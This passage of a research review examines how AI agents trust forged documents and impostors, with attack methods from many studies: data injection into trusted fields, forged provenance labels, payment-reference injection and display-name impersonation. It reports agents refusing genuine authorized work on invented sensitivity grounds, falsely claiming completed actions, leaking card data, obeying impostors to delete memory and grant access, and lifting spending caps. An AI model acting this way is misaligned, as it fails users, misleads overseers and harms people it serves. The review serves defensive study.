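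Repetition could reverse that order. When a table from a social media user appeared twice, the models favoured it over a single table from a government agency, although the second copy added no evidence. When two social media users shared one table, the models usually still favoured the agency's, which suggests that repeated text influenced them more than the number of people behind it. Instructions to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore the original order.

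In these tests, the models had to choose between equally plausible facts without reasoning step by step. When "Can't be answered" was added as a third option, the order stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models. Most of them rarely chose it, even though nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

The names of real sources have similar effects. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models near-identical news stories, papers and products attributed to different real sources. Several models consistently favoured some sources over others, and telling them to disregard the source was largely ineffective. The preferences depended on the subject. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, was chosen in 51% of comparisons for groceries and 97% for electronics.

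The models usually ranked a source's web address about the same as its name if the two looked alike. Khan and colleagues warn that this exposes agents to brand impersonation, since an attacker might benefit from an identity that merely resembles a trusted one. Asking models directly which sources they prefer is not a dependable way to gauge this risk, because in both studies their stated preferences sometimes differed from those they showed in a task.

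### Claims of verification and signs of expertise

A document can also describe itself as reliable. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that models had answered correctly and added a note saying that a "verified source" gave a different, wrong answer, with no evidence that the source had been verified. The note changed 45% to 88% of the correct answers in seven of the eight models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer changed the fewest answers and the claim of verification changed the most, so the effect depended partly on the note's wording.

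Professional presentation can have a similar effect. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source described a plausible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for its sample size. Those figures added about 74% as much influence as valid statistics did. Yet the models nearly always identified the impossible margin when they saw the same claim alone and were asked for a statistical review.

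A separate review would not necessarily solve the problem, because the reviewing models also criticised every valid claim. When Pradhan and Goley included instructions to check the statistics in the original task, the models that trusted the impossible figures less also trusted the valid ones less. This is a practical version of the trade-off in the impossibility argument, although here the text contained the evidence needed to tell impossible figures from valid ones.

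### Tool results and plain text

A forged document reaches the agent as the result of a tool call, which might make its claims look like the outcome of a lookup. Bronder (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 5 in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain. Bronder planted a wrong code in the conversation and varied where it appeared.

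In the first study, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when that code was in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it was in an earlier statement by the assistant. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. A third study undermined one explanation for this difference, that tool results carry special weight. In that study, the user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and told the model to inspect both. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the code was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text.

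The tool channel was therefore not necessary. The model seems to have relied on whatever the task presented as a record to use. It had no evidence that the code was wrong, so it may simply have been reasonable to comply and give it. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so it can't show how channels rank in general.

Two of Bronder's other results are relevant to defences. Marking the record as unchecked in a wrapper around the tool result did not reduce errors, which rose from 14 to 15 of 24. It also cut correct answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12 in trials where the record was right. In a separate run, the model could look up the true code with a tool. It did so in all 144 trials and never gave a wrong code. However, the check was free, the prompt invited it and the tool's answer was always correct. An agent handling a bank notice would seldom have such conditions.

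### The user's name and the bank's name

None of these experiments used a bank or a payment, so applying them to the account notice is an inference. A bank resembles the institutions that models favoured in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, and it is an obvious authority on its own notices, much as Best Buy is on electronics. The bank's name would probably make a model more likely to trust a forged notice, and a web address that resembles the real one and a statement that the details are verified might add to that trust. The user's request to deal with the bank's notices also presents the document as something to use, as the announcement did in Bronder's third study. These factors would help a genuine notice equally.

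If the model mistakes a forger for the user, the forger can also give the agent new tasks unrelated to the notices. A forger it mistakes for the bank should only be able to supply information for the current task, though in the example that is enough to divert the payment.

Kumar and Chopra found evidence that models process endorsements from a "verified source" and from a self-described expert user partly separately. They tested the "verified source" note and a note in which the user claimed to be an expert, each backing the same wrong answer. They then identified the pattern of change, or direction, that each note produced in the model's hidden states and removed it. In three open-weight models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11.

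The separation is incomplete. The two directions pointed almost the same way, and in one of the three models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. Still, a developer who trains a model not to defer to its user's mistaken claims can't assume it will also stop deferring to a false source. Kumar and Chopra recommend testing for each kind of deference separately.

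Removing the source direction also reduced wrong answers by about 20 to 31 points when the false endorsement appeared in a simulated retrieved document. But the experiment measured answers to questions, not whether an agent that accepts a false claim from a named source will then act on it.

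## Controlled tests of agents with genuine and forged sources

An agent that believes a forged document does harm only if it acts on that belief. To measure how often agents act, researchers give them simulated tools, such as an email account, and record which ones they call. SudoBench, by Siu and colleagues, tests the effect of source information most directly, by giving ten models the same request twice, once with authorization and once without.

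### What four runtimes check

The work began with the audit of four OpenClaw-family runtimes, which found that none gives the model a stable identifier for a message's sender. Siu and colleagues also looked for checks that the runtimes make themselves. OpenClaw checks whether a message comes from the agent's owner, but only to reserve certain tools for the owner. This is deliberate, as the project's security policy covers only a personal assistant with one trusted operator, and the maintainers closed a report about the behaviour as "not planned". NemoClaw, Nvidia's version, adds a list of chats that may reach the agent. IronClaw uses its internal identifier to separate users' data. The researchers found no sender check in the SecLawAI code they traced.

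They found no check in any of the four runtimes that relates a tool call to what the user is allowed to do or to the document that prompted the call. Once one of these runtimes accepts a message, the model makes almost every authorization decision itself.

### One request, two authors

SudoBench consists of 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair have the same user prompt, document, tool and file, and differ only in one field from the runtime. The agent should carry out the request in one scenario and refuse it in the other.

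In one pair of tests, the user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items. The memo is headed as an internal message from the office of the Head of Strategy, and it asks for a client's contact list to be sent to a senior manager. Its text is identical in both tests. In the first, the runtime lists the Head of Strategy as the author and marks this as verified. In the second, the runtime lists an outside contact whose identity it could not verify, so the memo is in effect a forgery.

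In 45 pairs, like this one, the document has a different author in each half. In another 45, a verified colleague wrote the document in both halves, but the session has permission for the action in only one. The remaining 45 have no planted document, and a verified user directly requests an action that only some staff may take.

Siu and colleagues ran every pair under five conditions:

- **No context.** The model learns nothing about who wrote a document or what the session permits, as in the four runtimes.
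- **Source labels.** A header above each tool result names the author and gives the result of the runtime's check. The system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions from unverified sources.
- **Permissions.** The system prompt lists the actions that the session allows.
- **Both.** The model gets source labels and permissions.
- **Both, with blocking.** A check outside the model also stops every tool call that the agent should not make.

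The measure is joint pass, the share of pairs in which the model makes the call when it should and doesn't make it when it shouldn't. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. On tests that count only successful attacks, a model that always refuses would get a perfect score.

### What the labels changed

Without context, the models carried out both requests in 55.2% of all pairs and neither in 34.4%. The joint pass rate was 5.8%. This reflects only chance, because the model received identical input in both halves of a pair and passed only when it happened to respond differently.

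In the pairs where the author changed, source labels raised the joint pass rate from 6.2% to 49.6%. The models refused 91.2% of the unauthorized requests and completed 58.0% of the authorized ones. The table applies these refusal and completion rates to 100 forged requests and 100 genuine ones.

| Condition | Forged requests acted on | Genuine requests left undone | Joint pass |
|---|---|---|---|
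| No context | 56 | 42 | 6.2% |
| Source labels | 9 | 42 | 49.6% |
| Permissions | 16 | 50 | 35.8% |
| Both | 8 | 46 | 46.2% |
| Both, with blocking | 0 | 46 | 53.8% |

The labels stopped about 47 of the 56 forged requests that would otherwise have succeeded. The models left about 42 in 100 genuine requests undone with or without the labels. These failures could be more noticeable in practice than the successful forgeries, since most requests are genuine. If one request in 100 were forged and the same rates held, 10,000 requests with labels would include about 9 successful forgeries and about 4,200 genuine tasks left undone.

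Six of the ten models scored lower on these pairs when given both labels and permissions than when given labels alone, one of them by 15.6 percentage points. Siu and colleagues tried shortening the instructions, merging them and removing repeated details, but no single change eliminated the drop for every model they tested.

Results also differed widely between models. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo v2.5 Pro and GLM 5.1 refused 98% to 100% of unauthorized requests across the whole benchmark but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. Source labels alone did not improve Grok's joint pass, even in the pairs where the author changed.

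Source labels did not help when a verified colleague's document contained a request that the session might not permit. The joint pass rate was 4.9%, no better than chance. The list of permissions raised it to 50.2%.

The main result held in a second setting, a fictional hospital, where the joint pass rate with source labels was 56.7%. The format of the labels may have made them easier to use. Trusted labels were plain email addresses, while untrusted ones often included a display name or a note that the origin was unverified, so the models may have responded partly to how a label looked.

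### Why agents left genuine requests undone

Siu and colleagues had another model classify 500 failures on authorized requests, 200 of them from the pairs where the author changed. In 28% of those 200, the agent objected that the material was sensitive, for instance because it was HR data, without citing anything from the runtime. In 12%, it said authorization was missing, although the runtime had not reported this. Another 36% were too unclear to classify, partly because the records included only the start of each response. The rest included confusion about the task and requests for clarification.

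When the request was in a document, the models neglected genuine tasks less often if the tasks involved sending data outside the firm than if they involved HR, finance or client files. Many models therefore seem to judge a request partly by how sensitive its subject is, and that sensitivity is the same whether the memo is forged or genuine.

The models failed some authorized requests without refusing them. The simulation stopped each run after five turns, and with both kinds of context, 15% of the failures on authorized requests ended at that limit. Some followed an attempt to read a file that the simulation didn't provide. The failure rate of 42 in 100 is therefore an upper limit on how often the models deliberately declined genuine work.

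Some of the apparent successes were also accidental. The model sometimes reported that it had completed the action when it had never called the tool, and this counted as a correct refusal if the request was unauthorized. A user who received such a report would believe that the agent had sent the file. Counting only refusals that cited the authorization information lowers the joint pass rate with source labels from 49.6% to 44.7%.

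### What blocking can and cannot fix

When the runtime blocks every unauthorized call, no forged request succeeds, but the joint pass rate is still only 62.9% across the benchmark and 53.8% in the pairs where the author changes, because blocking doesn't help when the model fails to make a call it should have made.

Siu and colleagues calculated this check's effect from the runs with both kinds of context, without building the check. This method is valid for a check that only blocks calls. A real runtime could look up the answer in a list if it depends on permissions. If the answer depends on a document's author, the runtime would need a true label for the document, which a later section discusses. It would also have to know which document caused the call, which the researchers knew because they had written the scenarios.

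With blocking in place, context in the prompt made little difference on average. Models completed 61.0% of authorized requests with no context and 62.9% with both kinds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, completing only 31.9% without context and 60.0% with it. Reliable information about authority can therefore also make a cautious agent more useful.

### How far models discount an untrusted claim

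SudoBench tests requests, but a forged bank notice can succeed by supplying a false fact. A label marking the source as untrusted should make the agent give that fact less weight. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested this on five open-weight models with 450 tasks. In each task, the agent had to choose a tool and its inputs, such as the recipient of an email, and trusted evidence in the prompt determined the right choice. The researchers then added a claim that supported a different choice, and labeled it as coming from a trusted source in one version and an untrusted source in the other.

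Changing only whether the added claim was marked as trusted or untrusted changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases. The figure was only 1.7% when the claim supported the right choice. The models made the wrong choice 6.7% of the time without any added claim, 12.2% with a conflicting claim marked as trusted, and 9.5% with the same claim marked as untrusted. The untrusted marker removed about half of the errors that the conflicting claim had added.

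All of these runs included a rule about which sources could determine a choice. Without the rule, the error rate with an untrusted conflicting claim was 14.9%. The rule's effect ranged from an 18-point drop in the error rate for a Mistral model to no drop for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The rule also reduced errors when the conflicting claim carried the trusted marker, and the marker changed about as many choices with the rule as without it, so the rule seems to have made the models more accurate in general rather than better at taking sources into account.

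An untrusted claim can influence an agent more when better evidence is missing. In one task, the user had authorized two bags on a flight, but an old preference specified four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's authorization, the model chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. They found this pattern in 2.4% of comparisons across four models. An agent that takes a new account number from a bank notice similarly has nothing else in its input that gives the correct number.

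These rates come from tasks that deliberately mix good and bad evidence, so they don't estimate how often deployed agents make such mistakes. The marker was a line of text beside the claim, so the experiment also doesn't show whether models keep track of sources when material arrives through real tools.

### One claim on several pages

An agent might check a notice by looking for the same details elsewhere, which helps only if the other pages are independent of the notice. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models recognize when pages are not independent. The study gave twelve models 100 sets of five pages about fictional subjects. All five pages in a set depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing.

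Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5%. These five accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims backed by independent primary records, so caution alone does not explain their low rates.

A further test kept the wording neutral and changed only which pages cited which. In that test, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus clearly distinguished a single shared source from two independent ones. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet accepted most claims with a single source, so in the main test they had probably responded to the weak source's uncertain wording. That cue would not help against a forger, who has no reason to sound unsure.

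How the model received the source information also mattered. When Jiao and colleagues gave the worst-performing model a map of which page cited which, it still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established. When they told it what to conclude from the map, it presented none as established. In another test, GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of 100 weak claims when asked about their sources. When the next step in the process received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced that to 3.

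These experiments measured written answers, not tool calls. They still suggest that a runtime should give an agent a plain verdict on a document's source instead of the evidence behind it, and that the verdict should stay attached when the agent summarises the document.

### False labels

A forger can exploit verdicts of this kind by writing a false one into a document. Siu and colleagues tested this with 15 documents from unverified authors, adding to each a false label that named a verified colleague as the author. They kept the runtime's true label in place and used the system prompt to instruct the models to ignore any labels inside a document.

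The models carried out the request in 8 of 150 runs. Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.7 accounted for all eight. The other seven models never did, but with only 15 runs per model, the true rate for each could still be as high as 18.1%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

The false labels may not have caused all eight failures, since the models also acted on about 8% of unauthorized requests in the full set of 45 pairs under the same condition without false labels. False grants of permission were more effective, succeeding in 17 of 150 runs, including 9 of 15 for DeepSeek V3.2. Siu and colleagues used only simple forgeries and expect more elaborate ones to succeed more often.

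### Data that poses as trusted metadata

Choi and colleagues found much higher success rates for data injection, in which the attacker's text is disguised as trusted data such as an email's sender field. They first tested six models without agent software, using questions such as who wrote the first comment in a discussion. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks in records from services such as email, calendars and the software-sharing site GitHub, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks in summaries of web pages.

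The two studies used different models and tasks, but the gap may also be due to their instructions. SudoBench gave the models a true label and told them to disregard any others, while the main tests by Choi and colleagues included no such warning. When Choi and colleagues added random codes to the genuine field names and told the models to trust only fields with the right code, attack success on the service records fell to 3.0% or less.

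They then tested complete GPT-5.2 agents in AgentDojo, with 108 data injection attacks and the benchmark's 935 existing instruction attacks. The instruction attacks succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time, depending on the defence, and 0.2% of the time with no added defence. The data injection attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

| Defence added to the agent | Data injection attacks that succeeded |
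|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| A classifier that screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| A second model that reviews the agent's actions | 45.4% |
| A plan that the agent fixes before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes on field names | 28.7% |
| A separate model, without tools, that reads outside data | 25.0% |
| The same, with rules on where data may go | 23.1% |
| Rules that limit tool calls | 22.2% |
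| Strict tracking of data from its source to its use | 0.0% |

The classifier caught about a third of the instruction attacks but none of the 108 data attacks, because it looks for planted commands and the data attacks contain none. The reviewing model checks whether an action fits the user's request. In a data attack the action usually does fit, because only the data is false. The reviewing model flagged 14 of the 108 attacks but gave the correct reason for only one.

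Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it. The 23.1% figure for the less strict version is partly due to a programming error that made the software lose track of a value's source when the separate model extracted the value from a document. Choi and colleagues reported the error to the software's developers. With the random codes, the agent completed 83.3% of tasks, but the codes did not prevent attacks that added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in an account history that the agent was adding up.

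### Why a user's approval may not help

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attacks on six available agents. Three of these, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, could browse the web. When a user asked for a summary of a shop's product reviews, a false review could make the agent click a button the attacker chose, including one that bought a product. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection*, a short post on the laboratory's website, that Claude in Chrome placed an order this way and that the attack still works on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random identifiers for page elements.

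The other three were programming agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one demonstration, a developer asked the agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer. A stranger had posted a comment posing as the maintainer, and the agent ran the stranger's command on the developer's computer. In another, a false record of a code review led the agent to accept a change to a project without examining the code.

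Choi and colleagues reported the problems to all the vendors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them but may not have fixed them. Nanobrowser had not replied by the time of the paper.

Most of these agents asked the user for approval first, but their requests left out what the user needed to know. Claude in Chrome said only that it was about to click something, without saying which button or why. The programming agents gave more detail, but it came from the model that the forgery had already deceived. A developer told that the maintainer had recommended a command would probably approve it. Choi and colleagues did not measure how often real users approve such requests.

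The account holder in the bank example could have the same difficulty. If the agent asks whether to apply "the bank's new account details", the wording implies that the bank wrote the notice. A more useful request would show the old and new account numbers and the true address of the linked page. The runtime can supply all of these without relying on the model's description.

### Agents that suspect a fraud and comply

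An agent can also recognise that something is wrong and continue anyway. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) built Scammer4U, a benchmark of 91 fraudulent websites. They sent agents to the sites with a task and a user's personal details, including a payment card, a password and a US social security number. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, all smaller models in their families.

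With no guidance about privacy, the agents gave critical information to the attacker in 72.7% of sessions. The researchers then tried three increasingly detailed warnings in the prompt.

| Guidance in the prompt | All four models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 54.5% | 61.0% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| A one-line reminder | 62.4% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 81.8% | 83.8% |
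| A checklist for phishing | 51.9% | 19.1% | 38.9% | 68.5% | 81.4% |
| An instruction to stop and reflect before submitting | 49.4% | 24.0% | 36.1% | 60.7% | 77.4% |

Before running the tests, Roy and colleagues decided that a 30-point fall in leaks would count against their claim that prompts alone are not enough. The largest fall across all models was 23.3 points, so the claim narrowly held. But the best prompt did reduce leaks by more than 30 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash individually.

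The results were clearer for agents that had described a site as suspicious. Even with the instruction to reflect, these agents still gave away critical information in 35.9% of sessions. Some justified this by saying they had checked enough, or that the site looked like a real bank's login page. A model can therefore state a correct judgement of a source without that judgement affecting its next tool call. In SudoBench, by contrast, many agents were too reluctant to act on genuine requests.

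In the case that gave the paper its title, Llama 4 Scout submitted the card number before writing that it "strongly" suspected a scam. A warning at that point can't prevent the leak, although it could still prompt the user to cancel the card. Roy and colleagues conclude that a defence should intercept the submission rather than wait for the agent to express doubt.

The agents leaked nothing on ten legitimate websites that requested the same kinds of information. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the legitimate tasks they completed, because an agent that refused to fill in any form would also leak nothing. Joint pass was designed to detect this kind of failure.

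### What simulated tools and fixed attacks can show

Controlled tests can isolate causes that are hard to identify in real incidents. Roy and colleagues compared pairs of Scammer4U sites that differed only in how subtle the fraud was. The leak rate was 7.2 points lower on the subtle sites, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Subtle frauds seemed more dangerous than blatant ones across all the sites, but they happened to be in website categories where agents leaked more anyway. Similar paired comparisons found no reliable effect from urgent language, a standard feature of frauds against people.

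Simulated tools also limit what a careful agent can do. SudoBench ends a run when the model replies without calling a tool. An agent that asks the user whether the memo is genuine therefore fails if the memo is genuine and passes if it is forged, even though asking may be right in both cases. The agents also had no way to telephone the supposed author or find the original memo. The benchmark measures how models use a label they already have, not how well they would investigate without one.

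Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adapted emails showed that a model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still fail against new ones. The same may be true of models with near-zero rates for injected instructions in AgentDojo. Those attacks had been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train models against such patterns, whereas the data injection attacks were new. Part of the gap between 0.7% and 50.0% may therefore come from earlier training against the older attacks, and developers may be able to narrow it with further training.

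None of these rates predicts how often a deployed agent will cause a loss. Half of SudoBench's scenarios are unauthorized by design, and every agent in the main Scammer4U tests went to a fraudulent site. Actual losses also depend on how many forgeries reach an agent, what it has permission to do, and whether a bank or a person catches the mistake afterwards. The Scammer4U sites did look realistic. Sixteen reviewers shown a mixture of these sites and captures of real phishing sites told them apart only 47.5% of the time, about as well as guessing. However, the simulated sites lacked the methods that live ones use to evade security tools, and Roy and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the problem.

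## Tests on real products and reports of real attacks

In tests of real products, the agent works with a real browser, mailbox or banking app, so the results don't depend on how well someone simulated the tools. But many of these tests come from companies that sell protection against the attacks, and few include a success rate. Reports about criminals usually establish what an attacker sent or published, but not what any agent did with it.

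In a demonstration, researchers deceive an agent under conditions they have arranged, which shows that a failure is possible. An attempt occurs when a criminal sends or publishes material meant to deceive agents, and it shows that someone thinks the attack is worth trying. Neither proves a loss, which requires evidence that a deceived agent harmed its user.

The cases also differ in what the agent did without approval, which affects how much the user can undo.

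| Unauthorised action | What the attacker gains | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Entering credentials | Access to an account | Change the password, after noticing the theft |
| Buying or paying | Money | Ask the bank or card company for a refund |
| Disclosing data | A copy of the data | Replace a card number, but not a home address |
| Sending a message in the user's name | The recipients' trust in the user | Send a correction |
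| Handing over control of the agent | Whatever the agent can reach | Revoke its access and restore what it changed |

### Credentials entered

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes the company's 2025 tests of Comet, a Perplexity browser whose agent opens pages, clicks links and fills in forms. Guardio sells protection against online scams.

One test closely resembles the forged bank notice. The testers sent an email that posed as a message from an investment manager at Wells Fargo, a US bank, and linked to a real phishing page that had been active for several days. The email came from a new ProtonMail address, so a glance at the sender would have shown that it wasn't from the bank. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank and opened the link without checking it. It then treated the fake login page as genuine, asked the user to enter their credentials and helped fill in the form.

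The user was still involved, but because Comet opened the email, they never saw the sender's address or the link, which could have revealed the fraud earlier. Guardio argues that the agent in effect vouched for the page. That is plausible, but the test did not compare Comet's users with people who opened the email themselves, some of whom would also have been deceived. Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns browsers about known malicious pages, had not yet flagged the page.

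A customer of the online bank bunq would have had no suspicious address to look at. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a demonstration against the assistant in the bank's own app. Their company, Blue41, worked with bunq to secure it. The attack had two steps:

1. The attacker transferred €0.02 to a customer and wrote instructions for the assistant in the payment reference, a field that the sender of a transfer fills in.
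2. The customer asked the assistant for recent transactions. The software fetched the records, including the attacker's, and added them to the model's input. The model then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

The assistant could read the customer's account, so such a message could mention real transactions. It did not need permission to move money.

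In this case, the customer was using the bank's real app and reading a message that the bank's own assistant had produced. The transfer was real and the bank's record of it was accurate, but a stranger had written the words in the reference field. Authenticating the channel would therefore have confirmed who delivered the message, but not who was behind its contents. Labeling the whole transaction record as the bank's would have made things worse by giving the stranger's words the bank's authority. A useful label would have to apply to each field separately, since the record mixes trusted and untrusted data in the way that Choi and colleagues describe.

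The assistant already had filters. Vissers and Van hamme report that a crude injection was easy to catch, but a carefully written one was hard to distinguish from ordinary transaction data when a filter examined it in isolation. They discussed remedies with the bank, including withholding payment references from the model when it doesn't need them, restricting the links the assistant can show, and monitoring its output. Blue41 and bunq then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the vulnerability. That confirmation comes from the two parties involved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results also suggest that an attacker who adapts to the changes would be a harder test.

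### Purchases made

Guardio also tested whether Comet would buy from a fake shop. The testers used an AI website builder to create a fake Walmart store from a single prompt, opened it in Comet and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet refused because it found the site suspicious. In others, it asked the user to complete the checkout. But sometimes it placed the order without asking, using the address and card details saved in the browser.

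Guardio doesn't report how often each outcome occurred, so the test shows only that the failure was possible. Because the outcomes varied, a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. A user who saw the browser refuse a fake shop once could still lose money on the next attempt.

The user in this test had already opened the false shop, as someone might after following an advertisement, and the agent failed to catch the mistake. An assistant can also lead the user to a false shop. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, recounts that after the shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed, fraudsters built copies of the site for shoppers still looking for the brand online. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, reported in June that ChatGPT had listed some of these copies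 when users asked it about shopping.

These real frauds appeared in answers to real users, although a person still had to decide to buy. They were unusually hard to check because there was no longer a genuine website to compare the copies with. An agent that chose a fake shop and paid it would make both ChatGPT's mistake and Comet's.

### Data disclosed

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined how an agent gets from a trusted site to a hostile one. The study, led from Columbia University, covered Anthropic's Computer Use, which lets Claude operate a computer, and MultiOn, a commercial web agent. The researchers invented a refrigerator, built a professional website for it with a form that asked for a payment card, and then wrote posts about it on Reddit. They chose an obscure product so that real shoppers would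 be unlikely to find the posts, and they saved nothing entered in the form.

When Computer Use reached the fake site through a Reddit post, it gave away private data such as the card number and address in all 10 trials. When Li and colleagues gave it the link directly, the attack failed in all 10. They conclude that the attack depends on the trust agents place in established platforms.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of that trust because the post, unlike the bare link, also included an instruction to continue on the linked site. Testing the same post on an unknown site would separate the two explanations. The simplest posts, which had no images and gave little reason to visit the site, worked better than more realistic ones, which suggests that the instruction mattered. The sample is also small. The agent made no disclosures in 10 trials with a direct link, but its true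 disclosure rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

If the platform's reputation did play a part, the agent treated the host as the author. Reddit publishes what strangers write without vouching for it, and bunq's records similarly contain text that the bank did not write.

The rate of 10 out of 10 applies only to agents that have already reached the attacker's post. A criminal would also have to get agents to the post, and Li and colleagues deliberately did not try this on busy pages. They gave the agent the private data in advance, so it always had something to disclose.

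### Messages sent in the user's name

In another of Li and colleagues' tests, the hostile site gave the agent an email to send to one of the user's parents. Half of these emails were requests for money and half were requests for card details. Computer Use sent the email from the user's account in all 10 trials. The researchers had put the account's login details in the agent's standing instructions because the agent could not start in a browser where the user was already logged in.

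The parent would have had no forged address to detect. The email would have passed authentication, which checks whether a message really comes from the domain it names. Once an attacker can direct an agent, the next victim receives false text through a genuine channel. The best remaining check is to telephone the supposed sender.

A false claim of authority can also make an agent damage someone's reputation. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw and used Claude Opus 4.6 or the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and extensive control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it.

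After the two weeks, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, described an emergency in which a named person was threatening the owner and others, and asked Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its full contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about the message. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but an unrelated account suspension stopped it. The owner could send a correction, but it might not reach everyone who had heard the accusation.

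### Control handed over

The researcher got Ash to accept the false identity with a method from earlier in the study. There, a researcher who did not own Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris". This failed in the same channel because Ash noticed that the new name did not match the account's user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes.

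The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, Ash could not see the earlier conversation and relied mainly on the name and tone to judge who was speaking. It accepted the researcher as Chris and followed instructions to shut down its system, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and give administrative access to someone else.

The researcher's ID was the same in both channels, but Ash had something to compare it with only in the first, where the conversation linked it to someone who was not the owner. In the private channel, Ash had no record of whose ID it was. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions. This would work on Discord, but they point out that other services may not offer a stable identifier.

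The record would also need protection, because these agents could edit their own standing instructions. Anyone an agent once mistook for the owner could replace the owner's ID with their own. Abbas and Xu recommend that only a component outside the model should be able to change a record of identity, which would prevent this.

Ash's use of the ID seems to conflict with Siu and colleagues' audit, which found that OpenClaw did not give the model a stable identifier for a message's sender. The two studies may have used different versions of the software or different chat services. Either way, an owner can't assume that an agent sees the ID.

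Another researcher gained control of Ash by persuading it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory file. The constitution was on a web page that the researcher could still edit, and the researcher later added rules, some disguised as holidays with their own customs. When reminded to consult the document, Ash followed them. It tried to get other agents to shut down, sent emails without permission and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

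Ash had helped write the original, so a check when it saved the link would have found nothing wrong. The text at that link changed later. A runtime that verifies a document's source once and then trusts its address has the same weakness. This matters for the bank notice because the new account details are also on a linked page.

Shapira and colleagues also describe unsuccessful attacks, including a social engineering attempt and a request for help with email spoofing. The researchers were looking for failures, so their study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

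An attacker can also gain control by getting the agent to run a program. Li and colleagues set up a deliberately suspicious website that offered a file as VPN software. Computer Use downloaded and ran the file in all 10 trials that began from the attacker's Reddit posts. In a similar test by Guardio, a message posing as one from a doctor's office linked to supposed blood test results, and Comet clicked a button on the linked page that downloaded a harmless file. Guardio says the attacker was then in control of the agent, but the demonstration stopped at the download.

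### Later tests and fixes

The Guardio and Columbia results are now dated. Anthropic has since released several newer models, and MultiOn went offline before Li and colleagues could measure success rates for it. Later tests used different attacks but found similar failures in newer products. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which also placed an order because of a false review in Choi and colleagues' tests. Another attack poisoned an agent's memory.

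Spending limits have not reliably contained the problem either, because some agents can change the limits meant to constrain them. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed user-set policies and lifted the spending caps.

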